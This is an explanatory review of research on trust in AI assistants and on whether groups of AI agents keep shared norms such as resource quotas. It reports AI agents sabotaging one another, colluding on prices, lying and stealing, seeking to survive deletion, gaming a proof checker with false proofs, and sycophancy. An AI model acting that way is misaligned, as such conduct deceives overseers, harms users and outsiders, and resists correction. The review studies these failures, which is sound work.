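People expect different things of machines than of one another. Yasseri and colleagues describe a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which bots were better than human players at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage once people knew they were playing with bots. Findings about trust between people may therefore not apply to AI assistants.

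Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people discuss a controversial topic, such as whether space exploration is worthwhile, for a few minutes with an assistant based on GPT-5. They assigned each assistant a position for or against and an extroverted or introverted personality. Participants found an assistant more trustworthy, competent and warm when it shared their opinion. Sharing their personality had little or no effect on these ratings, except that introverts trusted the introverted assistant less than the extroverted one.

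Opinions differ from values, since two people who value security equally may disagree about whether space exploration provides it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing values by separating an adviser's reasons from its decision. They gave 121 people a questionnaire based on Schwartz's values, then eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers.

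Suppose a woman who values family more than achievement is deciding whether to accept a promotion. One adviser tells her to refuse it because her children need her. A second tells her to refuse it because she would then be free to take a better job later. A third tells her to accept it because the money would help her children. The first and third advisers reason from her values, and the first and second recommend refusing, which is the decision Park and colleagues judged her values to favour.

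When asked which adviser they would consult about a similar dilemma, participants chose the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision 40% of the time. They chose the adviser that matched both their values and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear an alternative argued from values they hold.

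That preference faded when participants considered giving the advisers new tasks, such as handling an apology or screening job candidates, and no adviser was a clear favourite. Participants rejected all the advisers in 12% of choices about consulting one, and in 38% of choices about letting one act for them in the same tasks. People with strong preferences between the values were also more likely to refuse to consult an adviser or have one draft a message.

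The dilemmas also show why value similarity doesn't reliably predict conduct. A farmer who values family might keep to her water quota so that her neighbours' children have water, or exceed it to keep the farm for her own children. Neighbours who know only that they share this value with her can't tell which she will do.

Eder and colleagues collected ratings, and Park and colleagues asked about hypothetical choices, so neither study measured reliance. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured a change in behaviour by comparing participants' decisions before and after they talked to an AI. The experiment varied how warm the AI was and how much it tailored its replies to the person, but not its values. In every condition, between 38% and 44% of participants switched from approving to rejecting an expert's proposal. Participants who thought the AI was more competent relied on it somewhat more.

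Researchers have also studied this question in simulations with only language models as participants. In *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (2025), agents with more similar values tended to rate each other as more trustworthy. Language models learn from what people write, so the agents may have been reproducing a common belief about trust, and their ratings aren't evidence of how people behave.

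### Trust that fits the facts

Even if shared values increase trust, the extra trust may be a mistake. Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the other party is. Suppose a farmer thinks each of ten neighbours who share her values has a 90% chance of keeping to the quota, and each of ten others has a 50% chance. If seven in each group keep to it, she trusted the first group too much and the second too little.

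In the experiment by Eder and colleagues, people thought an assistant was more competent when it agreed with them, even though the assistants were the same model with different instructions. Agreement about space exploration shouldn't make a model more capable, so at least some of the difference in ratings probably reflected how people felt about its position.

AI systems can also produce agreement through sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants expressed more trust in both the abilities and the integrity of a sycophantic model. Flattery can make the agreement seem insincere, though. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) found that a chatbot gained trust by adapting to users' opinions if its tone was neutral, but lost trust if it also kept complimenting them. Users thought the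 neutral version was more authentic, although it adapted to their opinions just as much.

A contractor who falsely claims to share his client's values is using the same trick. These experiments suggest he would be most convincing if he didn't seem eager to please.

Researchers usually judge how well trust is calibrated by looking at reliance, which they can observe. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) defines over-reliance as using an AI system when it is wrong or performs worse than a person, and under-reliance as not using it when it performs better. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people rely on AI more without improving the decisions they made with it, and in which citations increased trust even when they gave an answer little support. People can evidently respond to signs of trustworthiness without checking whether those signs are justified.

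One remedy is for an assistant to try to raise a user's trust when it is low and reduce it when it is high. In an experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a language-model assistant gave arguments for its recommendation when the user's trust was low, and any arguments it had for a different answer when trust was high. Among users with low trust, under-reliance fell from 65.1% to 44.4%. The assistant had to know how much each user trusted it, and it needed a good reason to want that trust to be accurate. A dishonest assistant could use the same information to decide when to flatter.

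Trust that an agent will keep a norm is harder to calibrate than trust in advice. The experimenters knew the right answers to their questions, so they could tell when users relied on the assistant too much. Neighbours at the reservoir would need to know how often an agent keeps the quota when it could safely break it, but they are least likely to see what it does on those occasions.

### The trust trap

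An agent can share someone's values, describe them honestly and still guide her badly if those values no longer suit her circumstances. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) studies this danger in a mathematical model of people with personal AI assistants. The model places three sets of values in the same space: those a user holds, those her assistant attributes to her, and those that would serve her best in her circumstances.

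If d is the distance between the user's values and the assistant's picture of them, the chance that she uses the assistant is

use = exp(−γd²).

If D is the distance between her values and those her circumstances require, the share of the attainable utility that she gets by acting on her own values is

utility = exp(−βD²).

Reliance falls faster with distance when γ is higher, and utility falls faster when β is higher. Suppose both parameters are 4, d is 0.1 and D is 0.8. The user relies on her assistant about 96% of the time, while her own values would give her only about 8% of the utility she could have. With Tomašev and colleagues' usual settings, a γ of 5 and a β of 2, the figures would be 95% and 28%. The low utility is therefore sensitive to β, but reliance is high in both cases.

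Tomašev and colleagues describe a trust trap. The user's reliance on an assistant depends only on whether it understands her, so nothing warns her when the values they share don't suit the conditions they face. A farmer who learned to farm in wet decades might value big harvests far above reserves, and her assistant might learn this preference perfectly. She would keep trusting its advice as the climate dried and the reservoir shrank.

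The trap is worse if the assistant also influences her. In the model, the assistant's picture of her values moves towards her current values at a rate λ. As she learns from experience, her values move towards those her circumstances require at a rate w, but they also move back towards the assistant's picture at a rate α, the strength of its influence. That picture is based on her past values, so with the assistant's influence she adapts to her circumstances more slowly.

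If circumstances drift at a steady speed v, and other people don't influence her, the two distances settle at

d = v/λ and D = v(α + λ)/(λw).

The assistant's influence, α, appears only in the formula for D. Stronger influence leaves the user further behind the world but no further from her assistant, so it doesn't reduce her reliance. The table uses invented settings, with v = 0.01, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05, and γ and β still at 4.

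| Assistant's influence (α) | Distance from assistant (d) | Distance from circumstances (D) | Use of assistant | Utility from her own values | Utility including delegated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 96% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 96% | 53% | 37% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 96% | 8% | 4% |

Delegating tasks makes matters worse because the assistant acts on a picture that lags behind even the user's own values.

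Sycophancy makes the trap harder to leave. Tomašev and colleagues represent it by a number s between 0 and 1, and multiply the exponent in the formula for how often a user uses the assistant by 1 − s. If γ is 4 and the assistant is 0.5 away from the user's values, she uses it 37% of the time when s is 0 and 82% of the time when s is 0.8, because she no longer notices how badly it understands her.

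Tomašev and colleagues use the term "value lock-in" for when this process keeps people attached to old values. In one simulation, they suddenly changed what circumstances required. People whose assistants influenced them weakly soon adapted, but those whose assistants influenced them strongly remained badly adapted and kept using the assistants heavily.

Lock-in could also slow changes in norms. Suppose the quota partly follows what farmers currently want, and their assistants hold those wants in the past. The quota will then adapt more slowly to a drier climate, which leaves the farmers with less reason to change. In this version of the model, the speed of change is

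v / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)),

where κ is how quickly institutions respond to people's values. If κ equals w, norms move at half the speed v when assistants have no influence. With an α of 0.3 and a λ of 0.1, they move at a fifth of it.

A faster-learning assistant would help, since raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 in the last row of the table would halve D to 0.4. Tomašev and colleagues also propose assistants that reduce their influence when a user falls out of step with her circumstances. But an assistant would first have to know what her circumstances required, and people often disagree about that. The model treats distance from the required values as a loss, although someone may be right to refuse to adapt to an unjust society. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resistance can be a moral necessity.

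These figures come from equations, not from observing people, and the evidence so far fits the model only in part. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), brief conversations with three commercial language models did shift the values people reported, towards openness to change and self-enhancement and away from conservation and concern for others. But the shift had receded by the next task. It also went in the same direction with all three systems, whereas the model assumes that an assistant pulls each user back towards her own past. Changes in belief can last longer. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study in which short AI dialogues reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

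## Do groups of AI agents with different goals keep norms?

Experimenters can choose the values of artificial agents and watch how their behavior changes, which they can't do with farmers. They give a group of agents a shared resource that it can deplete, then measure how much each agent takes. Most of these experiments don't state a rule. Experimenters instead measure restraint, such as leaving enough fish to breed, or payments into a common pot, and treat high levels as a sign that a norm has formed. This is a looser test than the reservoir quota, because an agent that takes too much may not have broken any rule it had accepted.

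### Agents that learn restraint

In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) trained simulated agents to collect apples in two games. In one, apples grow in patches, and a patch dies once an agent takes its last apple. In the other, apples stop growing unless some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted river. In the short run, an agent always does better by taking the last apple or leaving the cleaning to others.

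McKee and colleagues varied how much each agent cared about the others' rewards, which they expressed as an angle:

angle = arctan(others' average reward / own reward).

The angle is 0° when the others get nothing, 45° when they get as much on average as the agent does, and 90° when they get everything. Each agent had a target angle, which was 0° for a selfish agent, and lost points in proportion to how far the actual angle was from its target.

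Populations of only selfish agents failed to keep the river clean and often destroyed the apple patches. McKee and colleagues then examined one population per game in which targets varied around an average of 75°. Agents with higher targets were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch, and they kept further away from other agents, which stopped them from stripping the same patch together. They also cleaned more and set off for the river while apples were still in view.

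Caring about others didn't guarantee a good outcome. When every agent had a target of 90°, meaning it wanted to give everything away, groups collected far more from the apple patches than selfish groups did (about 1,553 apples' worth of reward against 588). But a few agents ended up with most of it, since someone still had to receive what the others gave up.

In *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024) simulated a pandemic in which 100 agents moved between home, a park, a café and a clinic. The norm was that infected agents must stay out of public places, and the simulations varied how agents reacted to violations. When no agents reacted, 61% of infected agents stayed at home. When healthy agents could force violators into quarantine, 96% did. When hints of disapproval, such as coldness, replaced about half of these sanctions, 99% stayed at home and almost no agents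 had to go into quarantine.

A second norm, getting vaccinated, emerged without anyone imposing it. In the society with hints, 94% of agents got vaccinated, compared with 82% when there were no reactions and 37% in the society that relied on quarantine alone. Quarantine seems to have taught agents to isolate themselves instead of getting vaccinated.

Agents in the society with hints also lost points for breaking the norm, to represent guilt, so the hints may not be the only reason they kept it. In another society with the same penalty, agents expressed disapproval but didn't treat it as a warning of future punishment, and 95% of infected agents stayed at home. Every message in the simulation was honest, and the agents all had the same kinds of goals. Tzeng and colleagues leave the effect of different values to future work.

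### A lake shared by language models

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, gave a similar problem to language models. In their simulation, GovSim, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they privately choose their catches, learn what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100. If the lake holds h tons and the agents take x, it recovers fully when

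2(h − x) ≥ h, which means x ≤ h/2.

From a full lake, the five agents can take 50 tons a month, or 10 each. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. Two other versions use the same mathematics, one with sheep on a pasture and one with factories polluting a river.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each version, using five copies of the same model as the agents. GPT-4o sustained the resource for all 12 months in 53% of runs, the most of any model, compared with 47% for Claude 3 Opus and 40% for GPT-4 Turbo. Most of the other models never sustained it for the full 12 months and usually destroyed it in the first.

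Much of this failure looks like incompetence. Models that did better on separate tests of sustainable choices, which they took alone, also made the resource last longer, and these scores accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time between models. When Piatti and colleagues reminded agents what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount, groups survived about four months longer on average. They based the reminder on the moral question "What if everybody did that?", but it also gave the agents the sustainable limit, so it may have worked because they no longer had to calculate that limit themselves.

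Talking also reduced overuse. Among the more successful models, agents that couldn't communicate overused the resource by 22% more than those that could. In most conversations, agents agreed on limits at or below the sustainable level. These agreements resemble the reservoir quota more than anything in the apple games does, because agents knew what the others expected and could still take more.

Piatti and colleagues also tested whether such norms would hold when a newcomer with a different goal joined. Four copies of GPT-4o had three months to settle into a pattern before a fifth joined that was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and catches became much less equal. In some runs the newcomer took a very large first catch, then cut back after the others objected.

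These scores are from 2024 models and are weak evidence of what current models can do. *Theory of Scene* (2026) gives agents a method for reasoning about shared situations. In one of its examples, all five agents take exactly 10 tons in the first month without any of them proposing it, but one month of restraint is a much easier test than a year.

Newer versions of the fishery also vary how hard restraint is. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), each of five agents needs 7 units of fish a round to survive. In the harshest version, the sustainable catch falls to 28 units while the group needs 35, so even perfect restraint can't feed everyone from the lake alone, and a death doesn't show that any agent broke a norm.

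Group size also matters, because equally greedy agents could seem to nearly succeed in a small group but fail badly in a large one. The fishery in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) starts with 3,000 fish, grows more slowly, and has 4 to 20 agents, who can each take up to 100 fish a round. If every agent always took the maximum, 20 agents would destroy the fishery in the second round, while 4 would destroy it in the 13th of 15 rounds.

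### Does reasoning make agents less cooperative?

Experiments with public goods games in 2025 mostly found that better reasoning made models cooperate less, which casts doubt on the idea that failure in GovSim came largely from poor reasoning. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models decide whether to contribute points to a pot that was doubled and then split equally among four players. A player got back only half a point for each point contributed.

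| Developer | Model without explicit reasoning | Paid in | Reasoning version or model | Paid in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 23% | R1 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | Same model with extended thinking | 93% |

Some of these pairs are separate models that may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in steps. Its cooperation fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial they ended with an instruction to "ensure self-interest", so the steps may have pushed the model towards keeping the money.

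In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a game. In each round, each agent chose between a group whose members could reward or punish one another and one where they couldn't, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The prompts contained no norms or goals for the agents.

Llama 3.3 70B, a model without explicit reasoning, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment with the same design. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. People gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, whereas every model gave more rewards than punishments.

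Another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed more on average as its reasoning effort increased, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The share of its contributions low enough to count as free-riding also rose, from 7% at low effort to 30% at high, although Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the high setting only once. More reasoning doesn't seem to consistently raise or lower cooperation, even within one model.

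By 2026, whether a model used reasoning no longer predicted so clearly whether it would cooperate. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models on four one-off dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, and all the recent ones consistently defected, with or without reasoning. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) instead found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-off prisoner's dilemmas. The company that made a model explained more of the variation between models than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability did.

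The agents' instructions may explain part of the disagreement between these two studies. Tewolde and colleagues gave agents selfish goals, which favour defection in a single game. Models look more cooperative in repeated games. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) simulated populations in which the more successful strategies spread, and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

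### Mixed groups and new rules

Different owners will probably choose different models for their agents. Li and Shirado tested groups of four agents over ten rounds, using GPT-4o, o1, or a mix of the two. All-GPT-4o groups kept cooperating and earned 3,932 points on average, while all-o1 groups earned 740. In groups with two of each, the cooperation rate started at about 58% and fell below 50%.

GPT-4o cooperated less after meeting o1, and o1 cooperated more after meeting GPT-4o, but GPT-4o changed more. This resembles the traffic-light experiment, in which people copied rule-breakers more readily than rule-followers. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, so a farmer comparing agents by income would have picked o1, even though it made the whole group worse off.

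Tewolde and colleagues tried changing the rules instead of the agents. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose the players sign a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator 2. The defector then gets 1 and the cooperator gets 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

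Another rule let players delegate their decision to a mediator that announced its plan in advance. The mediator could plan to cooperate for both players if both delegate, but defect for a player who delegates alone. Under this plan, if one player delegates, the other gets 2 by also delegating and at most 1 by refusing.

Contracts and mediators worked best across mixed pairings of models. Repeating the game also helped, but much less when partners changed each round, even though agents could see their new partners' records. Most of the reasons the agents gave involved their own payoffs. They didn't need to care about the other player to keep these agreements, which is a problem for the view that norms depend on shared values.

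### Incompatible goals

In these games, every agent has the same kind of goal, to get more points for itself. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also studies agents whose goals can't all be met. It reports that agents can treat one another as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but struggle when they meet as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

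In the main experiment on incompatible goals, three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model. There was no explicit rule against sabotage, but any human team would expect its members to avoid it.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised some of their code as another agent's. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out and then let them back in.

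Some copies of Mythos 5 proposed a contest to decide which programming language performed best. In one run, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The others accepted the result and gave up their own assignments. The losers kept a norm that the agents had made themselves, at the expense of the goals their users had given them, and those users might reasonably have objected.

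Agents can also keep norms that harm outsiders. Anthropic had three to eight agents act as competing sellers, each set to maximise its own profits. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices by watching public listings. At the reservoir, the farms' agents could likewise keep a pact perfectly among themselves while leaving the town short of water.

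In another experiment, agents shared a computer system with limited capacity. They flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run it accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. More restraint would have helped all of them, but they had no way to coordinate.

### Simulated societies

Some companies and researchers let agents interact with each other for days or months. In *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, Barkley (2026) reports the startup Emergence's account of its own simulation, Emergence World 2. The company ran seven identical worlds for 16 days, with different models in charge of each, and introduced shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation.

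Emergence says that agents lied, stole, gave in to social pressure and tried to hide their actions. In one case, they accepted false information without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. When they believed humans might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive deletion.

The worlds ran on different models, which differ in ability and training as well as in any values they have. The vote to kill may reflect something other than values, because even agents that cared deeply about justice might punish an innocent member if they believed a lie about it. To isolate the effect of values, Emergence would have had to compare worlds that differed only in their agents' values and run each one several times, since a single early theft could change what followed.

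The AI Village, a long-running project in which agents mostly pursue a shared goal, has the same limitation. Kozobarich (2026), in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes it as closer to a field site than a controlled experiment. She noticed that agents write guides for newcomers but don't point newcomers towards them. This matters for norms because a quota recorded in a file has no effect if no agent opens the file.

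Agreement in a large group isn't evidence that agents keep norms. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports an experiment by De Marzo and colleagues in which agents repeatedly chose between two meaningless options after seeing everyone else's choices. Most models tended to follow the majority, and groups of 1,000 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reach agreement. What they agreed on was a convention, like driving on the left. No agent could gain by choosing differently, so none had to resist a temptation to break it.

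### Do shared values help?

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) come closest to varying similarity itself. They had nine language models play a one-off prisoner's dilemma and told each model how similar it was to its partner, from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching fully to cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% but not at all at 100%.

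This was similarity in making decisions, though, and it can support cooperation between entirely selfish agents. Suppose the two farmers from the earlier example have one season and both plan to comply, which gives each of them 3. One considers overdrawing, and thinks that her neighbour, who reasons as she does, will make the same change with probability b. She then expects

5(1 − b) + 1 × b = 5 − 4b.

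Complying is at least as good as not complying if b is 0.5 or more. Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because her choice doesn't cause his. Some of the models used it anyway, and their explanations were mostly about their own payoffs and rarely about the common good.

The effect weakened with more than two players. If each of a player's four neighbours has an independent 0.9 probability of matching her, the chance that all four do is only about 66%. Some models also responded to similarity scores that were random noise, so a dishonest partner could probably win their cooperation by inventing a high score. Similar agents can also fail together. In one of Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemmas, agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at once.

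Only McKee and colleagues built different values into the agents and measured what the agents did. Their mixed populations earned a higher median reward than their uniform ones in both games, but the uniform populations had targets of 0°, 45° or 90°, while the mixed populations' average targets ranged from 15° to 75°. The two kinds can be compared fairly only at an average of 45°, where the mixed populations collected 764 in the apple-patch game and the uniform ones 666. That difference is small given how much results varied between populations. Both kinds collected almost nothing in the river game.

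So identical values gave no visible advantage, but this is weak evidence that similar values don't help. Even the mixed populations were fairly uniform, with targets typically within about 11° of the average, and none combined thoroughly selfish agents with thoroughly altruistic ones. The comparison also used rewards, not how often agents held back from taking the last apple.

GovSim's newcomer had a different goal, but it also hadn't seen the first three months, so either difference could explain the damage. Only three fewer runs out of 15 survived. Anthropic's three copies of one model presumably had much the same values and still sabotaged one another, which suggests that shared values aren't enough when goals conflict. The public goods studies mainly varied the model, its reasoning or the rules, so they can't show whether a cooperative model cares more about the group, understands the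 game better, or has just learned to sound generous.

In the 2025 simulation, language models gave higher trust ratings to partners with similar values, but the simulation did not measure whether the models kept norms. So there is almost no direct evidence that similar values make artificial agents keep norms. There is better evidence that concern for others does, at least in agents trained to have it, but two agents with similar values may both lack that concern. A proper test would keep the model, the average level of concern for others and the rules the same, vary only how much the agents' values differ, and count how often each agent breaks an agreed norm when it could get away with it.

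## Why can agents that behave well alone break norms together?

Suppose every owner at the reservoir wants to keep the quota, and each has tested their AI agent alone and found that it stays within its share. None of the owners is greedy, so the earlier worry about an agent faithfully serving a greedy owner doesn't apply. But the agents might still break the quota when they act together, so these tests aren't enough for the neighbours to trust them as a group.

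A group of agents can be less likely than a single agent to notice that a plan would break a norm, even though more agents should mean more checks. Suppose one agent working alone has a 60% chance of noticing that a plan would break the quota. If eight agents each had that chance independently, at least one would notice more than 99.9% of the time. But if each agent checks less because seven others are at work, and its chance falls to 5%, the chance that anyone notices is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, which is worse than one agent alone. If the eight are copies of one model that check as carefully as they would alone but all miss the same things, they notice 60% of the time, the same as one agent.

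Huang, Jiang and colleagues argue in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* that groups of AI models fail in ways that can't be reduced to the failures of individual agents. Experiments and incidents in 2026 suggest several ways this can happen.

### When nobody is responsible for the whole

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running the same model on 12 tasks. In ten of the tasks, a simulated consultancy wrote a proposal for a client whose problem resembled one that a real company had allegedly solved by breaking the law. One client, a regional bank that wanted to grow, was in the same situation as Countrywide Financial, which had faced a large settlement over discriminatory lending.

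Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents served business goals better than single agents, but scored 2.92 points lower on an ethics scale from 1 to 7. The scale came from the constitution that Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also found a gap.

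A team can work around a member that behaves well. When some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on, so the agent that wrote the final proposal heard mainly from those willing to help.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied five Claude models on similar tasks to find out what causes such gaps. In one task, a single agent or a team wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

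No program could catch 95% of sepsis cases and stay within budget. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445. The budget covered treatment for at most 14 people, which would miss at least half the cases.

In each team, a project manager divided the program into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, who couldn't contact one another. All nine agents were copies of the same model. A second task was to recommend 50 news articles, where the goals clashed because most of the popular articles were misinformation. In the programming task, the safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught, and in the news task it is the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation. The table shows how far the teams' average safety scores fell below those of single agents.

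| Claude model | Sepsis gap (percentage points) | News gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task. The sepsis results alone would suggest that more capable models make worse teams, but the news results don't fit that pattern. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

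Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group do less about a problem because someone else could deal with it. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané studied this in bystanders to emergencies in the 1960s. In a team of coders, this could lead someone working on one part not to run the whole program, so she would never see that it was sending sick patients home. Or she might see this and do nothing because the fault was in somebody else's part.

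Another model read the agents' transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Accounting for these three behaviours shrank the difference to 4 points, which was no longer statistically significant. On the news task, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, and this effect wasn't statistically significant, so diffusion of responsibility is a much weaker explanation there.

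The evidence for this explanation is also weaker than the evidence for the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues chose at random which runs used teams, but they could only observe which agents tested the program. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support its judgments with quotations.

### What closed the gap

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried changing the teams. The next table gives the average improvement in the safety score over the original team, with the single agent's advantage for comparison.

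| Arrangement | Sepsis (percentage points) | News (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with both a document and a lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was one of the coders and had authority to change any part of the program to make the whole safe. Before dividing up the work, the project manager wrote a safety document that set out what the finished system had to achieve. Together, the lead and the document closed the whole gap on sepsis and about two-thirds of it on news. Each had uneven results alone, and the lead made almost no difference on news.

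The group chat helped some teams, but not reliably. Having agents criticise one another's work didn't reliably help either, even when reviewers were told to look for harm caused by the system as a whole.

Srinivasan and colleagues also told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. This didn't close the gap on sepsis, although giving the job to one coder usually helped a great deal. Diffuse responsibility would explain this, since eight agents with the same duty can each leave it to the other seven. The document seems to have worked differently, probably by making agents more cautious in their own parts of the work, since they didn't test the program more often.

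Because the goals conflicted, a team that missed sepsis cases to save money was following one instruction and neglecting another, which isn't quite the same as breaking an agreed norm. Principals also usually want agents to stay within their assigned tasks, and an agent that rewrote its colleagues' work whenever it disapproved could do a lot of damage. But the same model chose differently in a team than it did alone, which is enough to undermine predictions based on individual tests.

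The utility at the reservoir could face this problem even if its agents' goals don't conflict. Suppose one agent forecasts demand, another runs the pumps and a third reports the daily draw. Each could do its job correctly while the utility exceeds its quota, because none of them adds up how much water is drawn over the season.

People can also exploit this division of work. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation describes a hacking group that split an espionage campaign into tasks that looked harmless and gave them to separate Claude agents. Anderson concludes that a group doesn't necessarily have the safety properties of its members.

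### Copying a violation that works

In the team experiments, the agents mostly failed to notice or correct a problem. Agents may also break a rule knowingly after seeing others get away with it. This happened in Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), in which 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in a form a computer could check.

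The agents had a public message board, private messages and a library that automatically stored every accepted proof. An explicit rule against cheating, quoted in Import AI (2026), required proofs to be "mathematically genuine" and gave no credit for any attempt to get around the checks. Each problem went to the first agent with an accepted proof.

According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the agents solved 37 problems honestly in about an hour. One agent then found a flaw in the automatic checker that let it submit false proofs. Others learned the method from the library and private messages, and within about 27 minutes they had used it to claim the remaining 34 problems.

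Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, gives the breakdown:

- 9% of the agents exploited the flaw.
- 5% followed the rule at first, then cheated.
- 24% opposed the cheating.
- 62% never noticed it.

Some opponents audited suspicious proofs and warned other agents. Others organised boycotts, filed complaints or proposed repairs to the checker. Nobody had told them to do this. But they couldn't remove a false proof, reopen a problem or penalise a cheat, and nobody read their complaints during the run.

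Norm trust concerns what agents do when they could break the rule, so the 62% who never noticed the flaw provide little evidence about it. Among the 38 agents who knew about the flaw, 14 cheated and 24 resisted. The relevant violation rate is therefore 37%, rather than the 14% for all agents. A clean record can also be misleading, since some agents who have one may never have known that they could cheat.

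These agents were all copies of the same model, yet some followed the rule and others broke it, so sharing a model doesn't guarantee compliance. However, the experimenters had given the copies different mathematical personas, and the copies had seen different things by the time they had to choose. The result therefore doesn't rule out some effect of value similarity.

The agents that switched to cheating had reasons that fit the inequality g ≤ p·s + v. The Next Web reports that one of them, after seeing false proofs go unpunished, decided that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". Its estimate of p, the chance of detection, had fallen. At the same time, g, the gain from cheating, was rising, because cheats were taking the problems that honest agents were still working on. An agent in this position can start to cheat even if it cares about honesty as much as before.

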